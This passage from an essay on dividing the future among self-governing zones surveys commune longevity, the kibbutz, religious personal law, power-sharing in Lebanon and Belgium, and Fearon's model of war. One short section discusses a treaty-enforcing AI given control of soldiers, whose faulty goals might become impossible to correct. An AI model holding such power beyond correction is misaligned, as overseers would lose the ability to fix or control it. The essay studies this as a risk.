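Strict rules can help a community keep its members, even though they make membership less pleasant. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone showed how such rules can benefit rational members.

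Suppose a commune has ten members. A member who spends the evening helping at home produces 1 point of benefit for each of the ten, while an evening at the tavern gives 5 points only to the person who goes. If the other nine stay home, a member who goes out gets 14 points instead of 10. Everyone therefore goes out and gets 5. If the commune bans alcohol and the tavern loses its appeal, everyone stays home and gets 10.

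Strict rules can also keep out people who want the benefits of membership without contributing. This is the idea behind costly signalling, in which people prove their commitment by doing something that would not be worthwhile for someone who was faking it. Let *B* be the value of belonging to a commune. A requirement separates the committed from the rest if

cost to a believer < *B* < cost to a free rider.

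Suppose membership in a community is worth 10 points, and the burden of plain dress and dawn prayers is 3 points for a believer and 12 for a free rider. Only believers will join, so members can trust one another with shared money and spend less time checking who has done the chores. In *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, Sosis tries to explain why believers accept the short-term burdens of ritual. If they expect a reward in heaven, for example, dawn prayers may hardly feel like a burden.

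Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested costly signalling theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes by counting the constraints and rituals each imposed. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number made no difference in secular communes. Religious communes also outlasted secular ones with equally strict rules, so signalling can't be the whole explanation.

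One possible reason for the difference is that members of a secular commune can ask what a rule is for. If the founders ban coffee to save money, members may drop the ban once they can afford coffee. A rule believed to come from God is much harder to test. Bader and colleagues cite a similar argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that a secular commune has to deliver its rewards in this life, while a religious one can promise them in the next. Religious communes may also settle disputes more easily, because their doctrine establishes who is in charge.

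However, sacrifice can help groups that have no shared faith, at least briefly. In a laboratory experiment by Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), people could choose groups that reduced the value of money members kept for themselves. Such sacrifices could increase cooperation and leave members better off, even without shared beliefs or identity. But a commune has to keep people making sacrifices for decades, far longer than the few hours of a laboratory session. The secular communes in the historical data may also have been too short-lived, and too similar in how little they asked of members, to reveal a modest benefit from sacrifice.

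Twaddle describes a psychological explanation that doesn't depend on free riders. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, people who had gone through an embarrassing initiation rated a dull discussion group more highly than people who had joined easily. Members may value a community because they have given up so much for it, whether or not it is good for them.

### Later analyses

John Hall reanalyzed Kanter's data in 1988 and found that commitment was associated with a shared ethnic background as well as with belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the long-lived communities consisted of German-speaking immigrants. Rubin and colleagues suggest that such groups may have lasted partly because they were isolated in a new country whose language they didn't speak.

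In *The Success of American Communes*, Thies analysed 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937. Demanding more commitment and belonging to a pietist sect, one that stresses personal devotion, both improved a commune's chances of survival, but so did allowing some private property. For instance, the Harmony Society held its wealth in common but let members keep household gardens, and it reached about 1,000 people in 1817.

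Bader and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the importance of religion. They traced modern communes through two directories and found that religion made no statistically significant difference to survival once they controlled for other features, including size, age and land ownership. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.5, which would raise an 80% chance of lasting five years to 91%. Each year a commune had already existed raised its odds of survival by 8%.

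Religion may still matter despite this result. Missing answers reduced the sample for this analysis from 454 communes to 233. Religious communes in that sample still did somewhat better, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. They were also about three and a half years older on average. If faith had helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect. The directories also left out most Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the longest-lasting religious communities.

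### The kibbutz

The main secular exception is the Israeli kibbutz. The first dates from 1910, and a century later about 270 kibbutzim, most of them secular, had more than 120,000 residents. For decades, members pooled all their earnings and received equal shares, whatever work they did.

In *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, the economist Ran Abramitzky explains why economists would expect equal sharing to fail. The most able members can earn more elsewhere, the least able have the most reason to join, and anyone can slack off and still receive an equal share. The kibbutz founders avoided some of these problems because they believed in equality and joined too young to know who would turn out to be productive, so equal sharing was also a kind of insurance for them. According to Stanford Magazine, their children were less committed, and some of them left.

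Common property slowed departures from kibbutzim, because members who left could take their skills but not their house or their share of the swimming pool. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), Abramitzky found that productive members were the most likely to leave, but that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer people and stayed more equal.

Abramitzky could test this by comparing what happened to kibbutzim after a debt crisis that cost some of them far more wealth than others. Many had borrowed heavily in the early 1980s, when inflation was eroding debts. In 1985 the government brought inflation down from around 400% a year to about 20%, but borrowing remained expensive. At 15% interest above inflation, a debt doubles in five years. By the end of the decade the kibbutzim owed around $4 billion, and the government and banks agreed to write off part of it.

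Losing common wealth threatens equal pay. Suppose a kibbutz has two engineers who each produce $80,000 a year and eight other members who each produce $40,000, so an equal share is $48,000. Each member also receives housing and services from the common property, worth $35,000 before the crisis but only $15,000 afterwards.

| | An engineer who stays gets | An engineer who leaves gets | Each other member gets |
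|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis, equal pay | $83,000 | $80,000 | $83,000 |
| After the crisis, equal pay | $63,000 | $80,000 | $55,000 once both engineers have left |
| After the crisis, engineers paid $66,000 | $81,000 | $80,000 | $58,500 |

Before the crisis, the engineers stay even though the kibbutz pays them far less than they produce. After it, they would leave if pay stayed equal, so the other members are better off paying them more. By about 2010, roughly three-quarters of kibbutzim had moved to unequal pay, usually with a safety net for poorer members. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy later found that teenagers invested more in their schooling in kibbutzim that made this change earlier.

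The kibbutzim therefore survived as villages, but most gave up the ideal that had distinguished them. Abramitzky's evidence on who left comes from the 1983 and 1995 censuses and may not apply to other periods, according to a review of his book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*.

### Communities that grow through births

The Hutterites have kept their property in common for much longer. Their North American colonies grew from about 440 people in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, an average of 4.3% a year. Few outsiders joined, and women who had finished having children by 1950 had borne about ten each. In the 1995 directory, one Hutterite organisation reported 40,000 members, and Bader and colleagues dropped it from their analysis because it was so much larger than the rest.

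The Amish own their farms privately, but they grow in the same way. The Young Center estimated that there were about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 411,000 in 2025, which means the population doubled roughly every 21 years. If couples in such a community have six children each and 85% of the children stay, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the one before. With two children per couple and the same share staying, each generation would be 15% smaller.

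The Shakers' celibacy, one of the sacrifices in Kanter's theory, may have strengthened their commitment, but it also meant they had to recruit every new member. They took in orphans, most of whom left as adults. Their membership fell from a peak of about 6,000 in the 1830s to fewer than 50 by the time Schwartz wrote. Shaker farms and workshops were generally as productive as others in census records from 1850 to 1880, so poor work doesn't explain the decline.

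The Amish and Hutterites have spread mainly by having children who stay in the community, whereas Nozick expected good communities to spread by attracting members and imitators. Over several generations, a partition could fill with the communities that have the most children, even if hardly any outsiders would choose to live in them.

A population that doubles every 20 years grows 32-fold in a century and about 1,000-fold in two. At that rate, a zone with room for 100 times its founding population will be full after about 133 years. A zone with room for 10,000 times its founding population will be full after about 266 years, so making the zone 100 times larger only doubles the time.

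Other stars would not provide enough room for long if the population kept doubling every 20 years. If each founder owned 50 billion stars, their descendants would be down to one star each after about 710 years, long before anyone could have reached most of them. Travellers leaving Earth in every direction at a fixed speed could reach eight times as much space in 2,000 years as in 1,000, but the population would grow about 10¹⁵ times over the second 1,000 years.

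A fast-growing community with fixed borders would have to lower its birth rate, accept less for each person, send people away or acquire more land. Hutterites have mostly bought land. When a colony reaches around 130 people, it usually splits, and half its members move to a new farm. Neighbours have sometimes objected. Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites in 1942 and then limited where new colonies could settle until the early 1970s. Hutterite families have also become much smaller since 1950, so rapid growth need not last.

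People who leave could strain other zones as well. If a million parents have three million children and 15% of them leave, other zones have to absorb 450,000 people. If those who stay have families of the same size and the same share leaves, the next generation adds about 1.15 million. A default zone that promised to take everyone would have to keep growing, or other zones would have to contribute to its costs.

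### What the records leave out

Historians know most about communities that lasted, published newspapers or attracted famous visitors. Small groups that broke up within months may have left no trace, so early failure was probably even more common than the figures show. Modern records have similar gaps. Bader and colleagues couldn't establish what had happened to 96 of the 550 communes they started with, and about 700 others had reportedly declined to appear in the directory.

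Survival is also a poor measure of whether life in a community is good. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 existing communities and found that satisfaction with decision-making was unrelated to a community's age or to how much it required of members. This satisfaction was about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale in communities where members had equal power over decisions. The survey is weak evidence of whether members were happy, because the scale covered only decision-making and usually one person answered for the whole community. Some founders may not want a permanent community. A group that spends five years testing a way of raising children can succeed and then disband.

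All these communities depended on a surrounding state and economy. Courts protected their land, and neighbours bought their goods. The Oneida Community in New York, which practised group marriage, employed several hundred outsiders in its businesses before it became a joint-stock company around 1880. Outside society also took in everyone who left. Schwartz thinks American communes failed mainly because they couldn't compete with a society that offered more tolerance and opportunity. A zone surrounded by harsher zones might keep its members longer.

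### Would abundance help?

Abundance would remove several common causes of failure. Red Mountain, a Californian commune, closed after four years when somebody sold the land it used. A zone that owned its land securely would avoid this, and enough wealth would protect it from a debt crisis. If machines did most of the work, able members wouldn't have higher wages elsewhere to leave for, and idle members would be less of a burden.

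Ample resources would still leave other causes of failure. Earth Family Farm and Ecovillage, a former commune in Colorado, blamed its closure on too many short-term residents, poor leadership and the lack of a procedure for resolving conflicts. More money wouldn't have improved its leadership. It also wouldn't make children share their parents' convictions, and a Shaker colony with unlimited resources would still need recruits because its members are celibate.

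Abundance could even make communities less stable. People who need one another's labour and savings have a reason to settle their quarrels, and kibbutz members who would have lost their homes had a reason to stay. People with a personal share they could take anywhere could leave after the first bad argument. Communities might therefore break up more often, but a break-up would do much less harm if everyone kept enough to start again. For people to start again, the framework authority would have to let them dissolve or divide zones and found new ones long after the original division.

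## Separate laws without separate land

A group too small or scattered to run a zone could still keep its own laws if they applied to its members wherever they lived. Under such a system of personal law, a Catholic and a Muslim in the same block of flats might divorce under different rules. But someone would have to decide whose law applies when members of different groups trade, marry or have a dispute.

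Cases between members of different communities would be common. If ten communities of equal size are evenly mixed, about nine in ten chance meetings are between people from different communities. Personal law therefore suits marriage and inheritance, which people mostly settle within their own community, better than it suits theft, traffic or pollution.

### The Ottoman millets

The best-known example is the Ottoman Empire, whose Muslim rulers governed large Christian and Jewish populations for centuries. According to an account that became popular in the 1950s, the empire sorted these subjects into three communities, or millets (Orthodox Christian, Armenian and Jewish), and each governed itself under a religious leader in Istanbul from the mid-fifteenth century until the early twentieth. In *Burying the Millet System*, Ueno (2025) explains that historians have long doubted this account,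 though political scientists still cite it as a model of coexistence.

Christian and Jewish courts judged marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance among their own members, and they could hear business disputes too. But Kuran (2004) reports in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities* that criminal cases went only to Islamic courts, as did almost any case that involved a Muslim. Disputes between a Christian and a Jew usually went there as well, because each side expected the other's court to be biased.

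Church leaders had to buy a charter from the sultan to take office. According to Ueno, the government was interested in them mainly for this income until the late seventeenth century. The government then strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul so that they could stop Catholic missionaries from converting its subjects. From the mid-nineteenth century, it tried to control the clergy more closely because it feared they would give foreign powers an excuse to intervene.

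Non-Muslims paid a poll tax that Muslims did not. In the older account, the Orthodox patriarch also passed his whole community's taxes on to the government. Braude (2014) reports in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* that historians now consider such claims exaggerated, and describes the system as a series of local arrangements. Even the word "millet" was vague. According to a summary of Ueno's later research from Osaka Metropolitan University, the word meant a people with a supposedly common origin and culture, who might or might not share a religion.

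Yaman (2013), in *Jews in the Ottoman Millet System and Their Judicial Status*, is more favourable, arguing that communities had almost unlimited autonomy in family law. But Yaman also reports that officials could annul a marriage that broke the couple's own religious law, and that the state exiled or imprisoned clergy who allowed such marriages. A couple who disagreed with their church about whom they could marry might therefore have had to defy the state as well.

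### Switching courts

Christians and Jews could also take their disputes to an Islamic court, and many did. In seventeenth-century Nicosia, a third of the Islamic court's cases involved at least one non-Muslim, and 5% involved only non-Muslims. The Islamic court's records for Damascus from 1775 to 1860 contain no reference to a Christian or Jewish court. Kuran explains that Islamic courts had more power to enforce their decisions, kept authoritative records of property, and allowed more flexible business partnerships than Jewish law did.

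One party could move a case to an Islamic court without the other's consent, even after both had agreed to use their own community's law. Suppose a Jewish man with a son and a daughter dies and leaves 300 gold coins. Under traditional Jewish law the son inherits everything, while under Islamic law the daughter gets half as much as her brother, so she could gain 100 coins by going to the Islamic judge. This option protected people whom their own law treated badly, but it also let a dishonest business partner escape a contract. Moving a case out of an Islamic court required everyone's consent.

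Kuran argues that the option to use Islamic courts led the minorities' own courts to imitate Islamic law, so the system gradually destroyed the legal variety it was supposed to allow. A partition that lets people switch courts easily could have the same effect. Communities would treat their members better for fear of losing cases to other courts, but their laws might become very similar.

Muslims had no such choice, and Kuran thinks this eventually held them back. As Western Europe developed modern commercial law, hundreds of thousands of Ottoman Christians and Jews gained the protection of European states and began doing business under Western rules. By 1912 Muslims were 81% of the empire's population but only 15% of the 18,063 local traders named in its yearbooks. Contacts with Western merchants also helped the minorities, but Kuran argues that the choice of law made those contacts so valuable.

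### How the millets ended

*Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno, 2025) describes how the Greek revolt in the 1820s made Ottoman officials suspicious of non-Muslims in general. In 1856 the sultan issued the *Rescript of Reform*, which promised equal treatment and the same taxes for people of all religions. It sent criminal and commercial cases between people of different faiths to mixed courts. Each community kept its religious privileges, but an assembly of clergy and laymen would now oversee its worldly affairs. Families could still ask their community's council to settle an inheritance.

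An Ottoman decree of 1917 put marriage and divorce under state control, with separate provisions for Jews and Christians. After the empire collapsed, the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne promised Turkey's non-Muslims that they could settle family matters by their own customs. Turkey then adopted a single civil code in 1926, citing petitions in which minority representatives gave up this right. Açıkgöz and Keskinkılıç (2018), in *The renunciation of minority rights and the making of the 1926 civil law*, argue that the government presented these petitions as consent but used them to suppress minority rights. A partition could guard against this by preventing leaders from signing away the rights of individual members.

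### Choosing a nationality or a government

Two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, designed a secular version for the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs, Poles and others often lived in the same towns. Renner set out the idea in 1899, comparing nations to churches, which can share a city without dividing it. Bauer developed the idea in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907). Adults would declare their nationality on a public register. Each nation would then elect a council to run its schools and cultural institutions and tax its members to pay for them, while ordinary territorial governments handled everything else.

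Moravia, a Habsburg province, put Czech and German voters on separate registers in 1905 and tried to keep their schools apart. The historian Tara Zahra describes the results in *Kidnapped Souls* (2008). Czech nationalists tried to reclaim children whose parents had sent them to German schools, perhaps because German would help them find work. People had at first declared their own nationality, but from 1910 officials could investigate a family's nationality if someone disputed it, and could overrule the family's declaration.

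Estonia's 1925 law on cultural autonomy let people choose whether to register as members of a minority. Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority with at least 3,000 members could elect a council to run their schools and cultural life. The Germans and the Jews did, though by 1934 they numbered only about 16,000 and 4,400 in a country of 1.1 million. The Russians and Swedes mostly lived in areas where they could use ordinary local government instead. The system worked until the Soviet occupation of 1940, but it covered few of the matters that communities with incompatible ideals would clash over.

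In *Panarchy* (1860), the Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed that people choose their whole government by registering at a public office. Republicans and monarchists could live next door to one another, each under the government they preferred, and could switch by changing their entry. This would remove much of the difficulty of leaving a zone, since people could keep their homes, jobs and friends. It wouldn't help with anything neighbours have to share, such as air polluted by a factory that one government permits and the other forbids.

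### Family law in India and Israel

India has common criminal and commercial law, but Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis have separate rules for much of family life. The best-known dispute over these rules began when Shah Bano's husband put her out of their home in 1975 after 43 years of marriage. She sued for support under a general law against leaving relatives destitute, and he then divorced her. He argued that under Muslim law he owed her support only for about three months after the divorce. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld her award of 179.20 rupees a month.

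Many Muslim leaders objected that a secular court was interfering with their religion, and Shah Bano gave up her claim under pressure. In 1986 Parliament passed a law that seemed to limit a Muslim husband's duty to those three months. In 2001 the Supreme Court interpreted the law to require him to make fair provision within that time for his former wife's whole future. In passing the 1986 law, Parliament had treated the leaders' objections as the community's view, although Shah Bano, who had the most at stake, was a Muslim too.

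Under India's constitution, the state has a duty to work towards a uniform civil code. Goa has had a largely common code since Portuguese rule, and in January 2025 Uttarakhand became the first state to introduce one since independence. Uttarakhand's code bans polygamy, gives sons and daughters equal inheritance and requires unmarried couples who live together to register, but it exempts tribal groups. Gujarat appointed a committee to draft its own code the following month. Parliament had not passed a national code by the start of 2026.

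Supporters of a single family code say that a woman's rights shouldn't depend on her religion. Many Muslims fear that a Hindu majority would write its own customs into the code. A floor rule could guarantee everyone fair support and inheritance while leaving wedding ceremonies and other customs to the communities, so ending an injustice doesn't require a single code.

A Hindu and a Muslim can marry under India's civil marriage law, but they normally have to give 30 days' public notice, which can expose them to angry relatives. Israel has no general civil marriage. It kept the Ottoman practice of leaving marriage to religious authorities, so a Jew can't marry a Christian there, or one of the several hundred thousand Israelis whom the state classes as having no religion. Since 2010, a couple has been able to form a civil union if both are in that category. Other couples marry abroad, often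 in Cyprus, and the state registers them as married when they return.

### Shachar's divided authority

The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar proposed a way to protect people like Shah Bano without abolishing religious law. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she points out that family law determines who is married and who belongs to the group, and also divides property and responsibilities when a marriage ends. Shachar would give one of these functions to the group and the other to the state, so that neither had complete control. For example, a religious court could decide whether Shah Bano was divorced, and a state court how much support she received.

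Members could also take a matter from one authority to the other at preset points if the first had failed to give them a remedy. Shachar hopes that the risk of losing cases would encourage religious courts to reform from within. The Ottoman record suggests that courts do respond to such competition. Her rules would also be harder to abuse than the Ottoman ones, because a litigant couldn't switch just to get out of a bargain.

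Dividing the two jobs doesn't stop one from affecting the other, however. An Orthodox Jewish woman needs her husband's consent to a religious divorce, and he may withhold it until she gives up property that a state court has awarded her. Shachar would let her turn to the state if the religious court couldn't free her. But if her community didn't recognise a civil divorce, she still couldn't remarry within it.

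Sezgin (2018) asks whether Shachar's approach can also explain how secular courts affect sharia courts in Israel and Greece. Israel's Jewish majority controls both the civil and the rabbinical courts, so pressure from one on the other comes from within the group. Muslims might regard similar pressure on their courts as an attack by outsiders and become less willing to reform.

### Sharing a government

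Even if communities have their own courts, they still need a common government for everything else. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart described how deeply divided countries could share one. This arrangement, which he called consociational democracy, has four elements:

- **Grand coalition.** Leaders of all the main groups govern together.
- **Mutual veto.** Each group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
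- **Proportionality.** Groups receive seats, public jobs and money roughly in proportion to their numbers.
- **Segmental autonomy.** Each group runs its own affairs, such as schools.

One of Lijphart's models was the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants and secular groups had their own schools, newspapers and trade unions. In 1917 their leaders settled a long quarrel by agreeing that the state would fund religious and public schools equally.

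Vetoes work best with a few groups. If each group independently vetoes one proposal in ten, 81% of proposals pass with two groups, about 35% with ten, and about one in 38,000 with 100. A partition with many zones would therefore have to restrict vetoes to a few subjects or require several zones to object together.

In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), Donald Horowitz doubts that leaders can compromise as Lijphart expects. A leader who compromises may lose support to a rival who promises the group more. A majority that can win elections alone also has little reason to share power. Horowitz would rather make politicians depend on votes from other groups. In Nigeria's 1979 presidential election, a candidate needed the most votes overall and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. Such rules can encourage moderation, but they don't guarantee a small group any seats, so the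 group would have to trust politicians from larger ones.

### Lebanon's fixed shares

Lebanon combines power-sharing with religious family law. Its 1932 census, taken under French rule, found a narrow Christian majority. Rania Maktabi (1999) showed in *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* that the result depended partly on whom officials counted. They included many emigrants, most of whom were Christian, and left some people in Lebanon without citizenship.

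Under an unwritten agreement of 1943, Lebanon's president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament would have six Christians for every five Muslims, so the number of seats was always a multiple of 11. By 1960 there were 99 seats, 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims.

The Muslim population then grew faster because of higher birth rates and Christian emigration. The later population figures below are rough estimates because Lebanon has never held another census.

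| Period | Christian share of population | Christian share of seats | Seats per Christian, relative to seats per Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 population, 6:5 ratio | 51% | 54.5% | 1.15 times |
| Mid-1970s | About 40% | 54.5% | 1.8 times |
| Today | About 33% | 50% | 2 times |

Muslim leaders demanded a larger share, while many Christians feared that any change would leave them at the majority's mercy. Civil war broke out in 1975 and killed roughly 150,000 people over 15 years. The fixed ratio was only one cause. Armed Palestinian groups operated from Lebanon, the gap between rich and poor was wide, and both Syria and Israel invaded.

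The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament, now 64 each, and transferred much of the president's power to the cabinet. Parity appealed to Christians because they would keep half the seats however few of them remained. Rafik Hariri, a Sunni prime minister after the war, is remembered for saying that the Lebanese had stopped counting. If Christians were still about 40% of the population at the time of the agreement, parity would have reduced their advantage to 1.5 times as many seats per person as Muslims. Later changes have made that advantage larger than it was before the war.

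The agreement also included a promise to phase out sectarian politics, but this has not happened. Groups can still block one another, and parliament left the presidency vacant from 2014 to 2016 and again from 2022 to 2025.

Lebanese elections long included something like the cross-group voting Horowitz recommends. Each seat was reserved for one sect, but all voters in the district could help choose who filled it. Many Christians complained that Muslim voters were choosing Christian members of parliament. A rule that rewards moderate candidates can therefore leave a group feeling that its representatives don't represent it.

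### Belgium's adjustable shares

Belgium guarantees some shares and lets others change. Its cabinet must have as many French-speaking as Dutch-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister, although the country has more Dutch speakers. Some laws need a majority in each language group in parliament. Seats in the lower house, however, follow population, and the government reallocates them among electoral districts every ten years. French speakers can therefore lose seats, but Dutch speakers still can't outvote them on laws that need both majorities.

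In Belgium, regions hold most powers over land and the economy, while language communities are responsible for schools and culture. The French and Flemish communities both have schools in Brussels, and parents can choose either kind without registering as members of a community. Candidates for the city's parliament have to declare a language group, but voters don't.

The system is slow. After the 2010 election, parties took 541 days to form a national government. Belgium avoided civil war, but its rules can't be the only reason. It was also richer than Lebanon, its language groups mostly lived in separate regions, and no neighbour was arming them.

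### Membership and changing numbers

If rights or resources depend on belonging to a group, people may register for the wrong reasons. In the Hungarian village of Jászladány in 2002, non-Roma residents, including the mayor's wife, won most of the seats on a council meant to represent Roma. A waiting period could discourage this. Letting officials decide who belongs, as in Moravia, would give them power over people's private lives. It would also work badly for a partition based on idealized values, since people may change their minds about where they belong as they reflect.

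People who belong to no recognised group also need laws to live under and a way to hold office. Since 2009 Lebanese citizens have been able to remove their sect from the civil register, but every seat in parliament still belongs to a sect. In Bosnia, the constitution reserved the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this rule, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found it discriminatory. A partition could avoid such exclusion with a common civil law that anyone may choose, including couples from different communities, and seats for which anyone may stand.

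Shares could also combine a guaranteed minimum with regular population recounts. Suppose five groups share 100 seats. Each gets five, and the other 75 are divided in proportion to population. A group that shrank from 51% of the population to 33% would fall from about 43 seats to about 30. A recount every ten years would spread the loss over several elections, but the group would still have a reason to resist each count, and a growing group would have a reason to demand one early.

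Resources are easier to adjust than seats, because people could take portable personal shares with them to a new community without the need for a census. If parents also gave their children part of their own shares, neighbours would have less to fear from a community's growth.

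## Enforcement, conflict and long-run stability

Recounts and portable shares only work if someone can force an unwilling zone to hand over what it owes. But an authority strong enough to enforce the rules on every zone could also seize them all.

Suppose there are 100 zones of equal strength. An authority as strong as five zones could defeat any one of them but would lose to all of them together. If it were as strong as 150 zones, it could enforce any rule, but nobody could stop it from ruling them. The authority should therefore be stronger than any likely group of rule-breakers and weaker than the zones combined. Even then, it could conquer the zones one at a time unless the others defended a neighbour whose way of life they might despise. And if one zone grew as strong as the other 99 combined, an authority able to restrain it could also defeat all the others.

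### Three kinds of enforcer

Alexander's UniGov is a strong central authority. Zones could instead rely on a balance of power, joining forces against any zone that attacks another. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill describes another possibility, in which the parties to a treaty train an AI to enforce it and give the AI control over soldiers and police, most of which would be machines. They would store copies of the AI in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, the parties could reload the original to check that the newer ones still kept to the treaty.

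Each party would also have to verify that the others' military and police AIs obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

| Enforcer | If one zone attacks another | If a zone is cruel to its own residents | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | It can stop the attack | It can intervene | Its leaders seize power, or one group of zones captures it |
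| Balance of power | Other zones may help the victim | Neighbours gain little by fighting over it | One zone outgrows the rest, or allies stay at home |
| AI bound to a treaty | It can stop the attack | It can stop whatever the treaty forbids | Its goals or the treaty contain a mistake that nobody can correct |

The AI would be as powerful as a central government, so the dilemma remains. Its advantage is that the parties could examine its goals before giving it power, which they can't do with a future president. But the backup copies that protect it from sabotage would also make it hard to repair if it turned out to be faulty.

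### Fearon's model of war

Zones might need little enforcement if groups never gained from fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so both sides should prefer some peaceful split of whatever they are fighting over.

In his example, two sides dispute $100. War would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both. In general, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share *x* satisfies

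*p* − *c*ₐ < *x* < *p* + *c*ᵦ.

The more a war would use up or destroy, the wider this range becomes. The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. It would not cover the person described earlier, who would rather have an even chance of getting all matter than be guaranteed half.

Peace can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They can't always settle the disagreement by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. Japan might have convinced them by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work.

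### A declining zone and a growing one

Fearon also shows that two sides that agree about how strong each is may still fight because one can't make a believable promise. Suppose two zones, Holm and Vale, dispute a region that yields 100 units of resources every decade. Both value each decade's yield at 90% of the previous decade's, so the whole future yield is worth 1,000 units to each of them now. A war would cost each zone 100 units, and the winner would keep the region permanently.

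Holm would have a 70% chance of winning today. But Vale is growing, and by the next decade Holm's chance will have dropped to 20%.

If Holm fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 units. If it waits, a war next decade would be worth only 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100 units, so Vale will then offer it only 10 units a decade. Even if Vale gives Holm the region's entire yield this decade, peace is worth 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 units to Holm, so Holm attacks.

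Both zones would have done better by agreeing that Holm would always get 65 units a decade and Vale 35. That would be worth 650 to Holm and 350 to Vale, compared with 600 and 200 from fighting. But once Vale is stronger it has every reason to demand more, and Holm knows this. In Fearon's general version, the declining side attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*ᵦ(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the growing side's chances of winning now and later, δ is how much each period counts relative to the one before (here 0.9), and *c*ᵦ is the declining side's cost of war, measured in periods of the region's full yield (here 1). The left side comes to 0.42 and the right side to 0.01. With these numbers, Holm would keep the peace only if Vale's chance of winning rose from 30% to no more than about 34%.

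As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. Holm can have this fear without expecting an invasion or thinking Vale wicked. This fear is the best argument for a framework authority, because an enforcer that could hold Vale to the 65–35 split would leave both zones better off. Without one, Vale could try to reassure Holm by giving up some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did something similar when they let rivals make gains to match their own.

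Trade between zones can cause the same problem if what they trade has military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A zone might likewise refuse to sell a well-placed star at any price.

### Does space favour defence?

The balance of power would be much safer if attackers usually lost. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retells an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each settled by a civilization with the best technology physics allows. It considers three weapons:

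- **Lasers** arrive without warning. All the stars of a galaxy could together power a beam strong enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But light takes 2.5 million years to cross from Andromeda to the Milky Way, so the attacker would be aiming at where things were 2.5 million years ago, with a beam that takes as long again to arrive.
- **Projectiles** can steer towards moving targets. At 90% of the speed of light, though, they would give a defender who saw the launch about a quarter of a million years to prepare. The defender only has to push them slightly off course.
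- **Invasion ships** have to slow down when they arrive, and their exhaust makes them easy to see. As Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, they must also carry their braking fuel all the way. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, an attacker has to launch ten tonnes to land one.

A defender that spread its people among billions of habitats on unpredictable orbits would be very hard to destroy. Millidge compares attacking it to "trying to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, though perhaps not against an attacker that values destruction for its own sake.

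This is encouraging for zones the size of galaxies, but many zones would be much closer together. Neighbouring stars are only a few light years apart, and zones that share a computer have no distance between them. The best defence also requires a strange way of life, and people with ordinary values would be the least willing to move into the fog. In a stratified utopia they would also be the easiest to attack, because they would keep the Earth, whose position an enemy can predict billions of years ahead.

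If attackers have the advantage, peace can become impossible without an enforcer. In the $100 dispute, if whoever strikes first has an 80% chance of winning, attacking is worth $60 to either side. Each would need at least $60 to leave the other alone, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle. Zones in this position could agree to limit their weapons or keep them far apart, but they would need inspectors they trusted.

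Some weapons might defeat any defence. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone worries about self-replicating machines and about physical disasters that could spread through a whole galaxy. If 100,000 independent settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 10% in the first century and 63% over 1,000 years. Stone concludes that a settled galaxy would need extremely widespread and effective government. A balance of power would not prevent these disasters, though they are highly theoretical and AI monitors could perhaps travel with the settlers.

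Another drawback of strong defences is that they would protect a torturer as well as a monastery. If no outside force can enter a zone, only an enforcer that was inside from the beginning can enforce the floor rules there.

### Threats

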